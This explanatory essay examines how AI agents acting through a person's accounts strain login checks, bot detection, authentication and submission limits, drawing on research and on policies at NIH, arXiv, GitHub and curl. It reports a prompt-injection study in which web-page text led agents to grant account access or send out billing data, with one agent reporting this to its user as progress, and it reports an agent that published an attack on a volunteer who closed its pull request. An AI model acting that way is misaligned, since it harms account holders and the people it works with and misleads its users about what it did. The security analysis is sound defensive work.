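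Companies respond to false alarms by making exceptions. In October 2025, Datadog excluded logins from corporate VPNs. One of Microsoft's travel checks ignores locations that other people in the organization regularly use. If an employee's colleagues all have agents that sign in from Virginia, the check might also ignore a thief who signs in from there, although Microsoft doesn't describe such a case.

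At least one exception already exists for agents. In *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI invites websites to let its cloud browser through their firewalls. The browser signs each request cryptographically so that websites can recognize it. This is much safer than an exception for a location, because a thief who rents a server nearby can't forge the signature. But the signature only proves that a request came from ChatGPT. A thief could presumably enter a stolen password in the cloud browser of their own ChatGPT account, and those requests would also carry a valid signature, so websites that accept it should still check the login.

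Requests for a second factor may also protect the account less. In an "MFA fatigue" attack, a thief who already has the password sends approval requests until the user accepts one. Palo Alto Networks lists this among the techniques investigators should look for. Microsoft relies partly on users to deny and report requests they didn't start, but a user who approves requests for twenty agents may approve a thief's out of habit. No study has tested this with agents, but it follows fairly directly from how the attack works.

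Freeman and colleagues' system also adds every successful login to the history it uses to score later ones. They mention that attackers could exploit this by signing in repeatedly from addresses they plan to use later, but leave such attacks to future work. An honest customer's agents could change the history in the same way without anyone intending it.

In the Berlin example, suppose agents come to make up 30% of the customer's logins, all through the same cloud company, and the home provider's share falls from 90% to 63%. The middle part of the formula for the cloud company falls from 10 to 0.01 / 0.3, or about 0.033. Even with the fivefold penalty for the company's reputation, a login from its servers now scores only about 2.6 times as high as one from home, compared with 1,125 times before. An intruder who rents a server from the same company gets most of this reduction even with a new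 address, because the system gives new addresses from a familiar provider lower scores than those from an unknown one.

The score also depends on how many logins the account gets. If agents increase the account's logins tenfold, p(u|L) rises about tenfold, and the score of every login to the account, including an intruder's, falls to about a tenth. This makes some sense, because a randomly chosen login to a very busy account is less likely to be an attack, but the account's owner is no safer than before.

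A baseline can also form after only a few logins. Wiefling and colleagues found that eight past logins were enough for a stable system at Telenor, even at a high security level. Microsoft's check for atypical travel learns a new user's behavior for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. If a new employee's agents sign in ten times on the first morning, the learning period could end before the employee has shown any pattern of their own.

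This drift has limits. An intruder who uses a different hosting company and an unusual browser will still stand out. If the system gives less weight to old logins, agents that the customer no longer uses will gradually stop affecting the baseline. Agents that work in the user's own browser, or keep one session open for weeks, add few logins to the history. The risk is greatest when agents sign in often from hosting companies that rent servers to anyone. A separate baseline for each agent would avoid much of the problem, but the website would first have to identify which logins come from agents.

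### Would stronger keys make the guessing unnecessary?

One could argue that websites should ask for better proof instead of guessing from location. Wiefling and colleagues call risk-based authentication an interim solution until more secure methods are in place, and some of these methods now exist.

A *passkey* is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer stores and uses in place of a password. A thief can't guess it or trick the user into typing it on a fake website. Signal and Syntax reports that in April 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional security mode for ChatGPT accounts that requires passkeys or physical security keys and turns off password login. A stolen password doesn't work on these accounts, so an odd login location matters much less.

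Device-bound sessions protect the cookie after login. Ackerman and colleagues describe how they work in Chrome:

1. When the user signs in, the computer's security chip creates a secret key that nobody can copy off the machine.
2. The website issues a session cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. Before the cookie expires, Chrome proves to the website that it still has the key, and the website issues a new one.

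If malware copies the cookie to another computer, the cookie soon stops working because that computer can't provide the proof. Google has seen a significant reduction in theft of the sessions it protects this way, though it gives no figure. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the company turned the feature on by default in May 2026 for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, and administrators can't turn it off.

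Device-bound sessions also stop cookie copying that the user has authorized. According to *agentcookie*'s documentation, copied Google cookies expire within minutes, so the user has to sign in to Google once on the agent's machine. That sign-in gives the machine its own device-bound session and gives Google a login it can check. But as of August 2026, according to the same documentation, Google was the only broad adopter, and copied cookies still worked on the vast majority of sites.

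So the reply is largely right about stolen passwords and copied cookies, at least on websites that adopt these methods. But both methods confirm only that the right device is present, not whether a person or an agent is using it. If an agent works in the user's own browser, Chrome renews the session as usual, and every agent in that browser shares the renewed cookie.

Stricter logins may push agents to use the browser on the user's laptop. OpenAI's instructions for its cloud browser describe signing in with a password and a security code, but a passkey stored on the user's laptop can't be typed into a form. If a website accepts only passkeys and doesn't offer delegated tokens, the easiest solution may be to let the agents use the laptop's browser, where a login check can't detect them.

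## Can a service tell a customer's agent from the customer or an intruder?

A login check can't detect an agent that works in the user's own browser, but the website can still observe how the agent types, scrolls and clicks. Many websites use this behavior to calculate a *bot score*, an estimate of how likely it is that software is operating the browser. A high score used to be a fairly good reason to block a session, because few customers had software that acted for them. Now that more customers use such software, a high score still suggests that software is acting, but it doesn't show whether the account holder authorized it or wants this particular action.

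| Who is acting on the account | Is it software? | Did the holder authorize it? | Does the holder want this action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder, by hand | No | Yes | Yes |
| The holder's agent, doing its task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The holder's agent, misled by a web page | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief, by hand | No | No | No |
| A thief's agent | Yes | No | No |

A bank that blocks every session with a high bot score stops a thief's agent, but it also blocks a customer's agent that is doing its task, and it lets in a thief who doesn't use an agent. Looking for signs of theft instead doesn't solve this, because legitimate agents often resemble thieves, as they do in payment checks.

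### Is software acting?

Researchers have tested this in several experiments. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (*FP-Agent*, 2026) and Kang, Jeong and colleagues (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026) each built a test website and recorded how agents and people used it. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, 2026) compared one agent with existing recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (*Known By Their Actions*, 2026) recorded only agents and tried to identify the AI model controlling each one.

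The table gives the best score in each experiment. An F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Experiment | Agents | People | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 sessions each | 56 students, 546 sessions | F1 of 1.000 |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 sessions each | 30 people | 100% accuracy |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 agent, 1,025 sessions | 1,025 sessions | F1 of 1.000 for agents |
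| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, up to 1,050 tasks each | None | F1 of 0.96 for the easiest model |

Kang and colleagues, who call their system MARK, compared four kinds of evidence for identifying a visitor to a website. Behavior on the page was the best, identifying the visitor correctly in 100% of sessions. The timing of requests was correct in 86%. The HTTP headers, which accompany each request and describe the browser and its preferred language, were correct in 82%. The encryption handshake, in which a browser and a website agree on how to encrypt their connection, was correct in 77%. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had such similar handshakes and headers that neither kind of evidence ever identified Gemini correctly.

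Behavioral evidence takes time to gather, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a detector that used only behavior reached its best accuracy after roughly three minutes, when most agents had already finished their task. Adding browser details, such as screen size and fonts, cut that time to about a minute.

### What the detectors notice

When a person moves a mouse, the browser reports a continuous stream of positions. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested produced no such stream because their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once. Others pressed keys only a few milliseconds apart, far faster than any typist. The students typed more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

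Choudhary and colleagues explain where these differences come from. Their agent, Claude, controlled Chrome through Playwright, a tool that lets programs operate a browser. When a program scrolls a page, the page moves but the browser reports no mouse-wheel movement. When a program clicks, it holds the button down for almost exactly the same time on every click. Two measurements, the rate of mouse-movement reports and the variation in click length, were enough to find every agent.

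The detector therefore recognizes the tool that controls the browser rather than the AI model. Choudhary and colleagues had expected the agent's pauses for thought to identify it, but the detector worked just as well without measuring them. An ordinary Playwright script might look much the same to the detector, but the experiment couldn't test this because its bots were simulated.

The researchers also trained four detectors with only two categories, human and bot. Three of them classified between 30% and 39% of the agent's sessions as human, and the fourth classified none as human. When they added "agent" as a third category, the detectors made no mistakes about agents in any of 30 runs.

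Much of that improvement probably came from training the detectors on examples of agents. The researchers acknowledge that a two-category detector would also catch agents if trained to label them as bots. But a website using that detector couldn't treat a customer's agent differently from a spam bot, which is the main practical reason for a third category.

### Why perfect scores may not carry over

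A detector that makes no errors in 30 human sessions could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. Even a much lower rate would be a problem while agents are rare. In late 2025, agents made only about three payments per million on LexisNexis Risk Solutions' network. The company says agent traffic grew by more than 750% in the first half of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls*. Even after that growth, agents would make up only a few dozen per million, while a detector that mislabeled 0.1% of people as agents would flag about 1,000 people per million sessions.

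The people in these experiments were also unusually alike. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use the researchers' laptop, so the handshake and headers may have identified people well partly because they identified that laptop. Wang and colleagues recruited only undergraduates. A bank's customers include phone users, who produce no mouse movement, and people whose password managers fill in forms without any typing.

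Detectors can also lose accuracy on tasks or software they weren't trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained their detector on two tasks and tested it on a third, its F1 score using behavior alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser details added, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers these scores, so the detector may have separated people from agents better than they suggest. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their detector did little better than guessing when the software between the model and the browser changed, although training it on both kinds of software recovered most of its accuracy.

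Most of these results come from agents that did not try to hide. Choudhary and colleagues also tested disguised agents, and their detector still caught all of them. But Wang and colleagues warn that detection may get harder as agents behave more like people.

In practice, a person and an agent also sometimes share a session. Oscilar, which sells fraud detection, identified 198,538 agent sessions between September 1 and October 22, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions* (2026). Control passed between a person and an agent in about one in nine of the interactive sessions it classified, and in one in four for one leading agent that works inside the browser. If a customer lets an agent fill in a transfer form, then checks the amount and presses "send" themselves, a single label for the whole session would be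 wrong about part of it.

A free tool available to small websites may do much worse than the experimental detectors. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent all seven agents to their website. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which probably identified itself.

### Did the account holder authorize it?

An agent that identifies itself spares the website the guesswork. With Web Bot Auth, a method that several bot-detection companies now support, it works like this:

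1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one private and registers the other publicly.
2. The agent signs part of its request with the private key.
3. The website checks the signature against the registered public key.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol serves the same purpose for shops. Signatures are much harder to fake than a browser's description of itself, but agents don't have to use them. Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as not using Web Bot Auth, and an agent that does can choose which requests to sign.

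Estimates of how many agents identify themselves differ widely. Oscilar found no identifying header or signature in 15% of the agent sessions it detected. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September. The two companies have different customers and may also count different things. An agent that gives its name in an unsigned header has identified itself, but the website can't verify the name. Neither company can count agents it failed to detect.

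A valid signature, such as the one ChatGPT's cloud browser sends, shows which company's agent made the request but not whether this customer authorized it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved.

A token that names both the user and the agent gives better evidence of authorization. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the server that manages access, and the server issues a new token containing both identities. South contrasts this with current practice, in which many agents impersonate their users. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a version in which the server sends a consent request to a device the user registered earlier and issues the token only after the user approves.

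The same paper discusses a "Triangle of Trust", in which the user, the agent and the service must each verify the other two. An agent then can't get in merely because the service trusts the user. But this works only if the service supports such tokens and the agent uses them. An agent that clicks through the bank's website in the customer's browser presents only the customer's session.

### What BioCatch and Feedzai launched

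Some banks are buying tools that combine several kinds of evidence because they can't wait for every agent to carry the right token. In November 2026, the fraud-detection company BioCatch launched Agentic AI Risk Essentials. The Paypers reports that the product looks for unusual behavior and input generated by software, and checks the browser's permissions, the servers that agents run on and anything the agent declares about itself. It also covers agents that run in the cloud, including Meta's Muse. BioCatch already collects more than 3,000 data points as people use a bank's website or app.

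BioCatch reports that almost half of the agent activity it detected took place at account opening. It is hard to establish at that stage whether the account holder authorized the agent, because there is no account holder yet and the bank has no earlier behavior or known device to compare with.

For a bank's existing customers, Feedzai, another fraud-detection company, offers to tie each session cryptographically to a known customer and device. Feedzai's *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (2026) explains that this lets the bank see whom an agent is acting for. Once the bank has recognized a customer's agent, it can choose not to challenge that agent again when it acts for the same customer.

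An agent that runs on the customer's own laptop is more likely to be the customer's than one on a stranger's computer. But an agent started by someone else in the household can also run on that laptop, and so can malware, which is why Feedzai checks devices for signs of compromise. An agent in a cloud browser may have the customer's full approval and still not run on any device the bank recognizes.

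Feedzai reports three results from its technology:

- It detected 44% more fraud in the riskiest 0.1% of sessions, with no increase in false alarms.
- It made 6,000 fewer unnecessary challenges per million logins than competing technology.
- It reduced the number of security codes sent by text message by 41%.

These figures come from Feedzai itself, and none measures how well it recognizes agents or how often it mistakes a person for one. Pedro Barata, Feedzai's chief product officer, says that "personal and malicious agents can look very similar," but that the new product helps banks tell them apart.

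In a BioCatch survey of banks, 72% said it would be very difficult to distinguish legitimate AI-assisted actions from malicious or manipulated ones once agents commonly start transactions, according to Biometric Update's *Digital trust under threat from advanced fraud, AI agents*. BioCatch sells a remedy, so it had an interest in that answer, but banks gain little from exaggerating how hard they would find it.

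### Is this what the account holder wants?

A customer's agent can be genuine, authorized and on the right laptop, and still do something the customer never asked for. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested agents in a simulated signed-in session. In all 73 runs without a defense, text on a web page led the agent either to give an outside app access to the user's account or to send the account's billing data to an outside address.

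Hossen calls the agent a "confused deputy," a long-standing term in computer security for a program that has one party's authority but takes directions from another. The agent's requests look legitimate to the service because the session is valid. If the agent signs its requests, the signature is valid too, because the agent did send them.

A misled agent's behavior may not reveal the problem either. BioCatch also looks for signs that somebody is coercing or manipulating a customer, which may show in how the customer types and moves the mouse, but a misled agent has no reason to hesitate. One of Hossen's agents reported the approval to its user as progress on the task.

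Even when the agent was told to obey only its user, 7 of 10 attempts to gain account access succeeded with one of the two models Hossen tested. A check by the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the service received a list of exactly what the user's task allowed, such as access for a particular app to a particular account. The agents still sent the unwanted requests in all 70 runs with this check, but the service rejected every one. It accepted the request in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it.

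The service can make this check only if it knows the task and the user has been specific. In one of Hossen's scenarios, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup work without naming an address for the billing data, so the list was empty. The service would have refused even an address the user would have accepted. The check suits actions that people can specify in advance, such as a payment to a named supplier. It would help much less with a request like "find me a good apartment and arrange some viewings," where the user wants the agent to make choices.

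### One agent or twenty

None of this evidence reliably shows how many agent instances are working on an account. Behavioral detectors identify the type of agent, so they would give twenty copies of one agent the same label. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their system would treat two agents with identical software and decision-making as one. It can tell a Claude agent from a ChatGPT agent, so it would do better when an account has a mix of agents.

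A signature can't distinguish a company's agents either if they all use one key. A token that names the user and the agent could include a separate number for each instance, but only if its issuer assigns one. Tying the session to a device doesn't help, because twenty agents in one laptop's browser all share that device.

The most direct clue is overlapping activity. If text appears in eight forms on one account within the same second, a single person at a keyboard is very unlikely to be entering it. The experiments didn't test this because they examined each session separately. The service also couldn't be sure from overlap alone how many agents were running, since one agent can work in several browser tabs and twenty agents can take turns.

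## What happens where human effort was the only limit?

A funding agency can't tell how many agents worked on a grant application, just as a website can't count the agents in a customer's browser. This hardly mattered until recently, because a grant application, a research paper or a report of a security flaw took days or weeks to prepare. Most people sent only a few, so many of the institutions that read them never set a formal limit.

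Sometimes the effort a task required did little except limit how many people did it. Academic journals used to make authors follow elaborate formatting rules that differed between journals. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing, describes these rules as mostly useless in themselves. But following them took so much time that authors with little chance of publication often didn't bother to submit.

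### The reviewer's half hour

Suppose it takes ten hours to write a decent change to somebody else's program, and half an hour to review it. A programmer with ten hours a week to spare sends one change a week. If agents cut the preparation to five minutes per change, the same ten hours produce 120 changes, which take 60 hours to review.

review time needed = (sender's hours ÷ hours to prepare one) × hours to review one

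Sending a change now takes less effort, but reviewing each one still takes half an hour. Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open source programs, described the problem the same way, according to Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. Danjou, who has worked on open-source software for over twenty years, guesses that a person can send about five careless pull requests a day and an agent about five hundred.

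### Forty grant applications in one round

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, was one of the first large institutions to set a numerical cap where human effort had been the only limit. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. Its notice, NOT-OD-25-132, limits each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, starting with those due on September 25, 2025.

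The six include resubmissions, so a proposal that is rejected, revised and submitted again counts twice. Conference grants and grants whose codes begin with T are exempt. The rule also covers applications with several lead researchers, so colleagues presumably can't get around it by taking turns submitting.

NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few people. It gave the strain on reviewers as its reason, but the cap also affects who gets the money. If every application had a 20% chance, six would bring in 1.2 grants on average and forty would bring in eight. The budget doesn't grow with the number of applications, so most of those extra grants would come at other researchers' expense. (Forty hurried proposals would probably do worse than 20% each, so this overstates the gain.)

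NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. The University of California, San Francisco, requires its researchers to certify that their applications comply, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The cap is easier to enforce than this rule, because NIH only has to count applications, not work out who wrote them. All of NIH's evidence concerns researchers who used AI to write, and it reported no agents that applied for grants by themselves.

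### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission looks like real research. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its new policy, writes that before AI there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers. Moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it.

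Submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The cap includes rejected papers because they also take up moderators' time, as The Insider (2026) explains. A paper with several authors counts only against the author who uploads it. Since 2024, arXiv has also limited each person to three papers under review at once.

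In September, arXiv received about 1,300 submissions a day for somewhere between 150 and 300 volunteer moderators, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026). That is between four and nine papers each per day, fewer than the ten to fifteen abstracts that moderators used to skim daily, according to arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg (Singh, 2025). But skimming worked because bad papers usually looked bad, and Ginsparg told Singh that AI-written papers can be impossible to spot without more careful reading. If a paper takes fifteen minutes instead of one, nine papers take over two hours of unpaid work a day.

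Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers by other authors can wait days or weeks. A smaller site for engineering papers, engrXiv (2025), declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025 after an influx of plausible-sounding AI papers.

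Not everyone finds a surge in papers. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, paulgp found that machine-learning papers grew by 18% a year both between 2022 and 2024 and between 2024 and 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counts. arXiv's totals include papers that moderators later reject, and rejection rates have climbed sharply since 2023, so the moderators' work can grow much faster than the published literature.

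As in the NIH case, the evidence is about people using AI. Boboris and Dietterich both blame authors, and neither reports agents that submit papers unprompted. The totals also can't show whether an author used one chatbot or twenty agents.

### Why arXiv's total still rose

The cap had no visible effect on arXiv's total submissions in October, its first month. arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. In the year before the cap, submissions grew by an average of 3.7% a month, or about 55% in total, from the 26,000 that Singh gives for September 2025.

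This is less surprising than it sounds. A cap per person sets a ceiling on the total of

total = active people × cap

With a cap of two papers per person, 42,152 papers need at least 21,076 people to submit them. The cap blocks only a person's third and later papers, so its effect depends on how many of those there were.

arXiv's announcement doesn't give the number of submitters, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that in September 35,000 people sent one paper each and 500 people sent ten each.

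| | From the 35,000 | From the 500 | From newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, no cap | 35,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| October, same people, cap of two | 35,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 36,000 |
| October, with 6,000 newcomers | 35,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 42,000 |

The cap removes 4,000 papers, but newcomers who send one each add more than that. Even a cap of one would lower the last total only to 41,500. But the 500 prolific people now send about 2% of the papers, down from 12.5%. The total can therefore rise even when the cap works as intended on each account.

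Some evidence suggests that newcomers matter this much. Ginsparg told Singh in 2025 that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not from established authors who had started taking less care. He had watched his son ask a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced a professional-looking paper with no real content and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. Someone who does this once uses only one of their two places, so the cap doesn't affect them. Boboris, however, reports a sharp increase in submissions per author at open repositories generally. Both can be true, but the cap only helps with the increase per author.

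Some authors will also get around the limit. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors upload their papers. Five co-authors who take turns can submit ten papers a month. That is reasonable if all five did research, but one person using agents could submit just as many with the help of four friends.

October's figure is not enough to judge how well the cap worked. It covers only one month, submissions vary with the academic calendar, and nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted without the cap.

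### Strangers' code and strangers' bug reports

Open-source projects accept work from people they have never met, so they had even less protection than arXiv once that work took little effort to produce. Danjou reports that in February 2026, GitHub added two settings that let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from existing collaborators. By June there was a milder option, a limit on how many pull requests each outsider can have open in a project at once (Moraes and Wolf, 2026, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*).

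This is the only one of the four cases where agents clearly do much of the work, since they started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September. A person may still have chosen the task and checked the result. Danjou describes an agent that sent a change to the charting library matplotlib, which a volunteer closed because the project reserves some tasks for people. The agent then looked through the volunteer's coding history and published a blog post attacking the volunteer as insecure and territorial.

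Danjou cites one developer's estimate that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. The merge rate for agents' work across GitHub is far higher, but neither number is good evidence of the quality of what a stranger's agent sends to a busy project.

The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had a further problem because they paid people who reported security flaws. This *bug bounty* ran from April 2019 to January 31, 2026, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

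The Stack reports that the bounty had paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each. According to Danjou, fewer than 5% of reports were real by the end. At 5%, the average report earned its sender about $57. Someone who spent twenty hours on a report would average less than $3 an hour, so only people who thought they had found a real flaw had a good reason to try. Someone who had a chatbot write one in ten minutes would average about $345 an hour, or about $35 even if only one such report in 200 succeeded. The project once received seven reports in sixteen hours.

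Stenberg tried milder measures first, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. One was a form with a question about whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans did little, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg blames people for the problem, not AI, and the evidence supports this view, since the cases involve reporters who used AI to chase a reward, not agents acting alone.

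curl still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. In a notice that TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, the project concluded that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to make up problems. The change also takes the reward away from people who use AI well. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to mjtsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

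A cap per person would probably not have saved the bounty. If a banned reporter can return under a new name, so can one who has used up a monthly allowance, and the formula would then count accounts instead of people. NIH can enforce a cap more easily because it knows who leads each project it funds. arXiv falls in between. Gault reports that since January it has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, so a second identity would need one too.

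### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Where | What it restrains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per period | NIH, arXiv | Each person's yearly or monthly total | The overall total grows with the number of people |
| Cap on open items | GitHub, arXiv | Each person's share of the queue | Quick rejections make room for more |
| Access through trust | arXiv endorsements, GitHub's collaborators-only setting | Strangers | Newcomers need contacts |
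| No reward | curl | The reason to send junk | Good work goes unpaid too |
| Closed channel | GitHub's off switch | Everything | Good contributions are lost |

A cap on open items adjusts to the reviewers' pace. Over a long period, the most that one person can send is

rate = open items allowed ÷ average time to a decision

If a project allows each account three open pull requests at a time and takes ten days to decide on each, one account can send about nine a month, however many agents it has. If the volunteers fall behind and take thirty days, the account can send only three. The limit also caps the queue, so fifty outsiders can never have more than 150 pull requests waiting. If the project instead capped each account at two new pull requests a month, the same fifty people could send 100 a month, and if the volunteers could review only 80, the backlog would grow by 20 every month.

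A limit on open pull requests works poorly when reviewers are fast. If an agent can have three open at once and a volunteer rejects each bad one within ten minutes, the agent can send 18 an hour, and reviewing faster only brings the volunteer more work. arXiv avoids this because it applies a monthly cap as well as a limit on open papers.

Institutions can also punish bad work after it is submitted. Authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv risk a year's suspension, but only if moderators find what its scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence," according to CERN Courier (2026). Someone has to read the paper closely to find that evidence, and moderators already have too much of that work. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that anyone can police the rule at scale.

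### Honest people who send a lot

Caps also restrict people who did nothing wrong. Some prolific arXiv authors told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output. A medical researcher with ten sound proposals now has to drop four. If each has a 20% chance of being funded, dropping four lowers the chance of winning at least one grant from 89% to 74%, a real loss for someone whose salary depends on a grant.

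The cap does give that researcher a reason to choose the best six, roughly as effort used to. It also protects the researcher from competitors who send forty. For someone on arXiv, the cap often causes only a delay, because a third paper can wait until next month. An exemption for people with a good record would reduce the harm further, but it would let agents working for established people submit more than agents working for newcomers.

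A more serious objection is that effort was never a fair filter, because it kept out people who had something worth sending but lacked the time, staff or fluent English to prepare it. Singh mentions researchers who use AI to clean up their prose because English isn't their first language. If agents let such people take part for the first time, some of the growth in submissions is a benefit, and an institution that tries to restore the old volume will exclude them again.

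This objection is strongest against closed channels and endorsements, which hit outsiders hardest, and much weaker against a cap per person. A newcomer with one agent gets the same two places on arXiv as a famous professor with twenty agents, and waits less because the professor can't fill the queue. But the institution still has to find reviewers for all the newcomers.

A cap also suits some channels much better than others. Researchers can usually choose which papers to write, but a tenant whose landlord breaks six rules has six complaints to file, and a limit of two a month would delay four of them.

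## Do the account holder's money and standing set the real bound?

Much of what people do through an account uses up something they have, such as money, credit or other people's trust, although sending a grant application or bug report uses up almost nothing. Adding agents doesn't give the account holder more money, credit or trust. If money and standing are what really limit an account, the number of agents sharing it matters much less.

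### Why speed might not matter

Suppose a freelance designer has $5,000 in the bank, a $1,000 overdraft, the right to sign contracts for her own business, and a good reputation with a few dozen clients. Fifty agents acting for her can spend at most $6,000 between them. They can't sign for a company she doesn't work for, and her clients won't trust them more than they trust her. As Zhang and Xu argue, delegation changes how she uses her rights but doesn't give her new ones. She could have done everything the agents do in an afternoon herself in a month or two, so their speed only makes her reach the same limits sooner.

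Some products rely on the same idea. In May, the US broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents. An agent trades from a separate account and can reach only the money the customer deposits there. For purchases, it gets a virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer controls. A customer who puts $500 into the trading account and doesn't borrow can lose up to $500, whether one agent trades there or fifty.

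The argument is right for ordinary spending if the cap counts all the payments in time, which not every cap does. But it leaves out the possibility that the account holder might have noticed a problem before the money was gone.

### Forty-two hours or fifty minutes

Suppose the designer's agents start paying for advertising that nobody will see. She has $5,000 available, and each agent spends $2 a minute.

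time until the money runs out = balance ÷ (number of agents × spending rate)

| Agents | Spending per minute | Money runs out after | Lost after eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | about 42 hours | $960 |
| 5 | $10 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $4,800 |
| 10 | $20 | 4 hours 10 minutes | $5,000 |
| 50 | $100 | 50 minutes | $5,000 |

If she checks the account after a night's sleep, one agent will have spent $960 of her $5,000. Fifty agents would have spent all of it within the first hour. The most she can lose is $5,000 in every row, but with one agent she would have to ignore the account for almost two days to lose that much.

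A pace limit gives people more time to intervene. If the designer checks the account every eight hours and wants to lose no more than $1,000 between checks, she would need to limit the whole account to about $2 a minute, and fifty agents together could then work no faster than one. She could instead check every ten minutes, or keep only $1,000 where the agents can reach it.

Keeping less money in the account is the simplest of these, and a defender of the argument would say that it makes pace limits unnecessary. That is often true for money, though a low balance doesn't work if the agents need to buy a $4,000 computer. Reputation and legal authority are harder to ration, because an account holder can't move part of their reputation into a separate account as they can with money.

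Time to intervene also helps little if the holder gets no usable warning. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade and lets the customer disconnect an agent with one tap. But fifty agents that each trade once a minute would produce 3,000 notifications an hour, and most people would mute them. Robinhood warns that trading by agents can move quickly and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

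### Money that comes back

The designer can spend her $5,000 on advertising only once, but a trader who buys shares and sells them an hour later gets most of the money back and can use it again.

Suppose agents buy and sell shares with the whole $5,000 two hundred times in a day and lose 0.1% each time to trading costs. They buy about $900,000 worth of shares in total, and the account loses about $900, though it never had more than $5,000 at stake at once. The extra trading could move the price of a small company's shares, though nobody would notice it in a giant company's.

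Until this year, US customers who made four or more day trades (buying and selling the same security within a day) in five business days had to keep at least $25,000 in the account, as Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* (2026) explains. FINRA (2026), the body that supervises US brokers, replaced the rule on June 4, though brokers have until October 2027 to switch. The new standards drop the trade count and require customers who trade on *margin* (partly with money borrowed from the broker) to have enough of their own money for their market exposure at each point in the day.

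FINRA therefore dropped a limit on pace and kept a test of the customer's money, which is consistent with the argument. But it doesn't require brokers to apply the test in real time. A broker may work out the day's largest shortfall in a single calculation, and the customer must then cover it as promptly as possible. If a customer habitually pays late and leaves a shortfall open for more than five business days, the broker must stop them from adding to their borrowing or short positions for up to 90 days.

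That schedule probably suits people who trade by hand, since they can make only a limited number of mistakes before the end of the day. Agents could make hundreds of leveraged trades before the broker does the calculation. FINRA designed the standards so that brokers can instead block each excessive trade in real time, which avoids this problem.

### Losses larger than the balance

Contracts, like margin trading, let people lose money they don't have. Imagine a caterer with $30,000 in assets and a kitchen that can handle two weddings on a Saturday. Twenty agents answer inquiries, each sees the same free Saturday, and each accepts a booking. The caterer has the legal capacity to sign all twenty contracts, because legal capacity determines what kind of contract a person can sign, not how many. If the caterer owes $5,000 to each of the eighteen couples left without food, the total is $90,000,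 and $60,000 of it will go unpaid.

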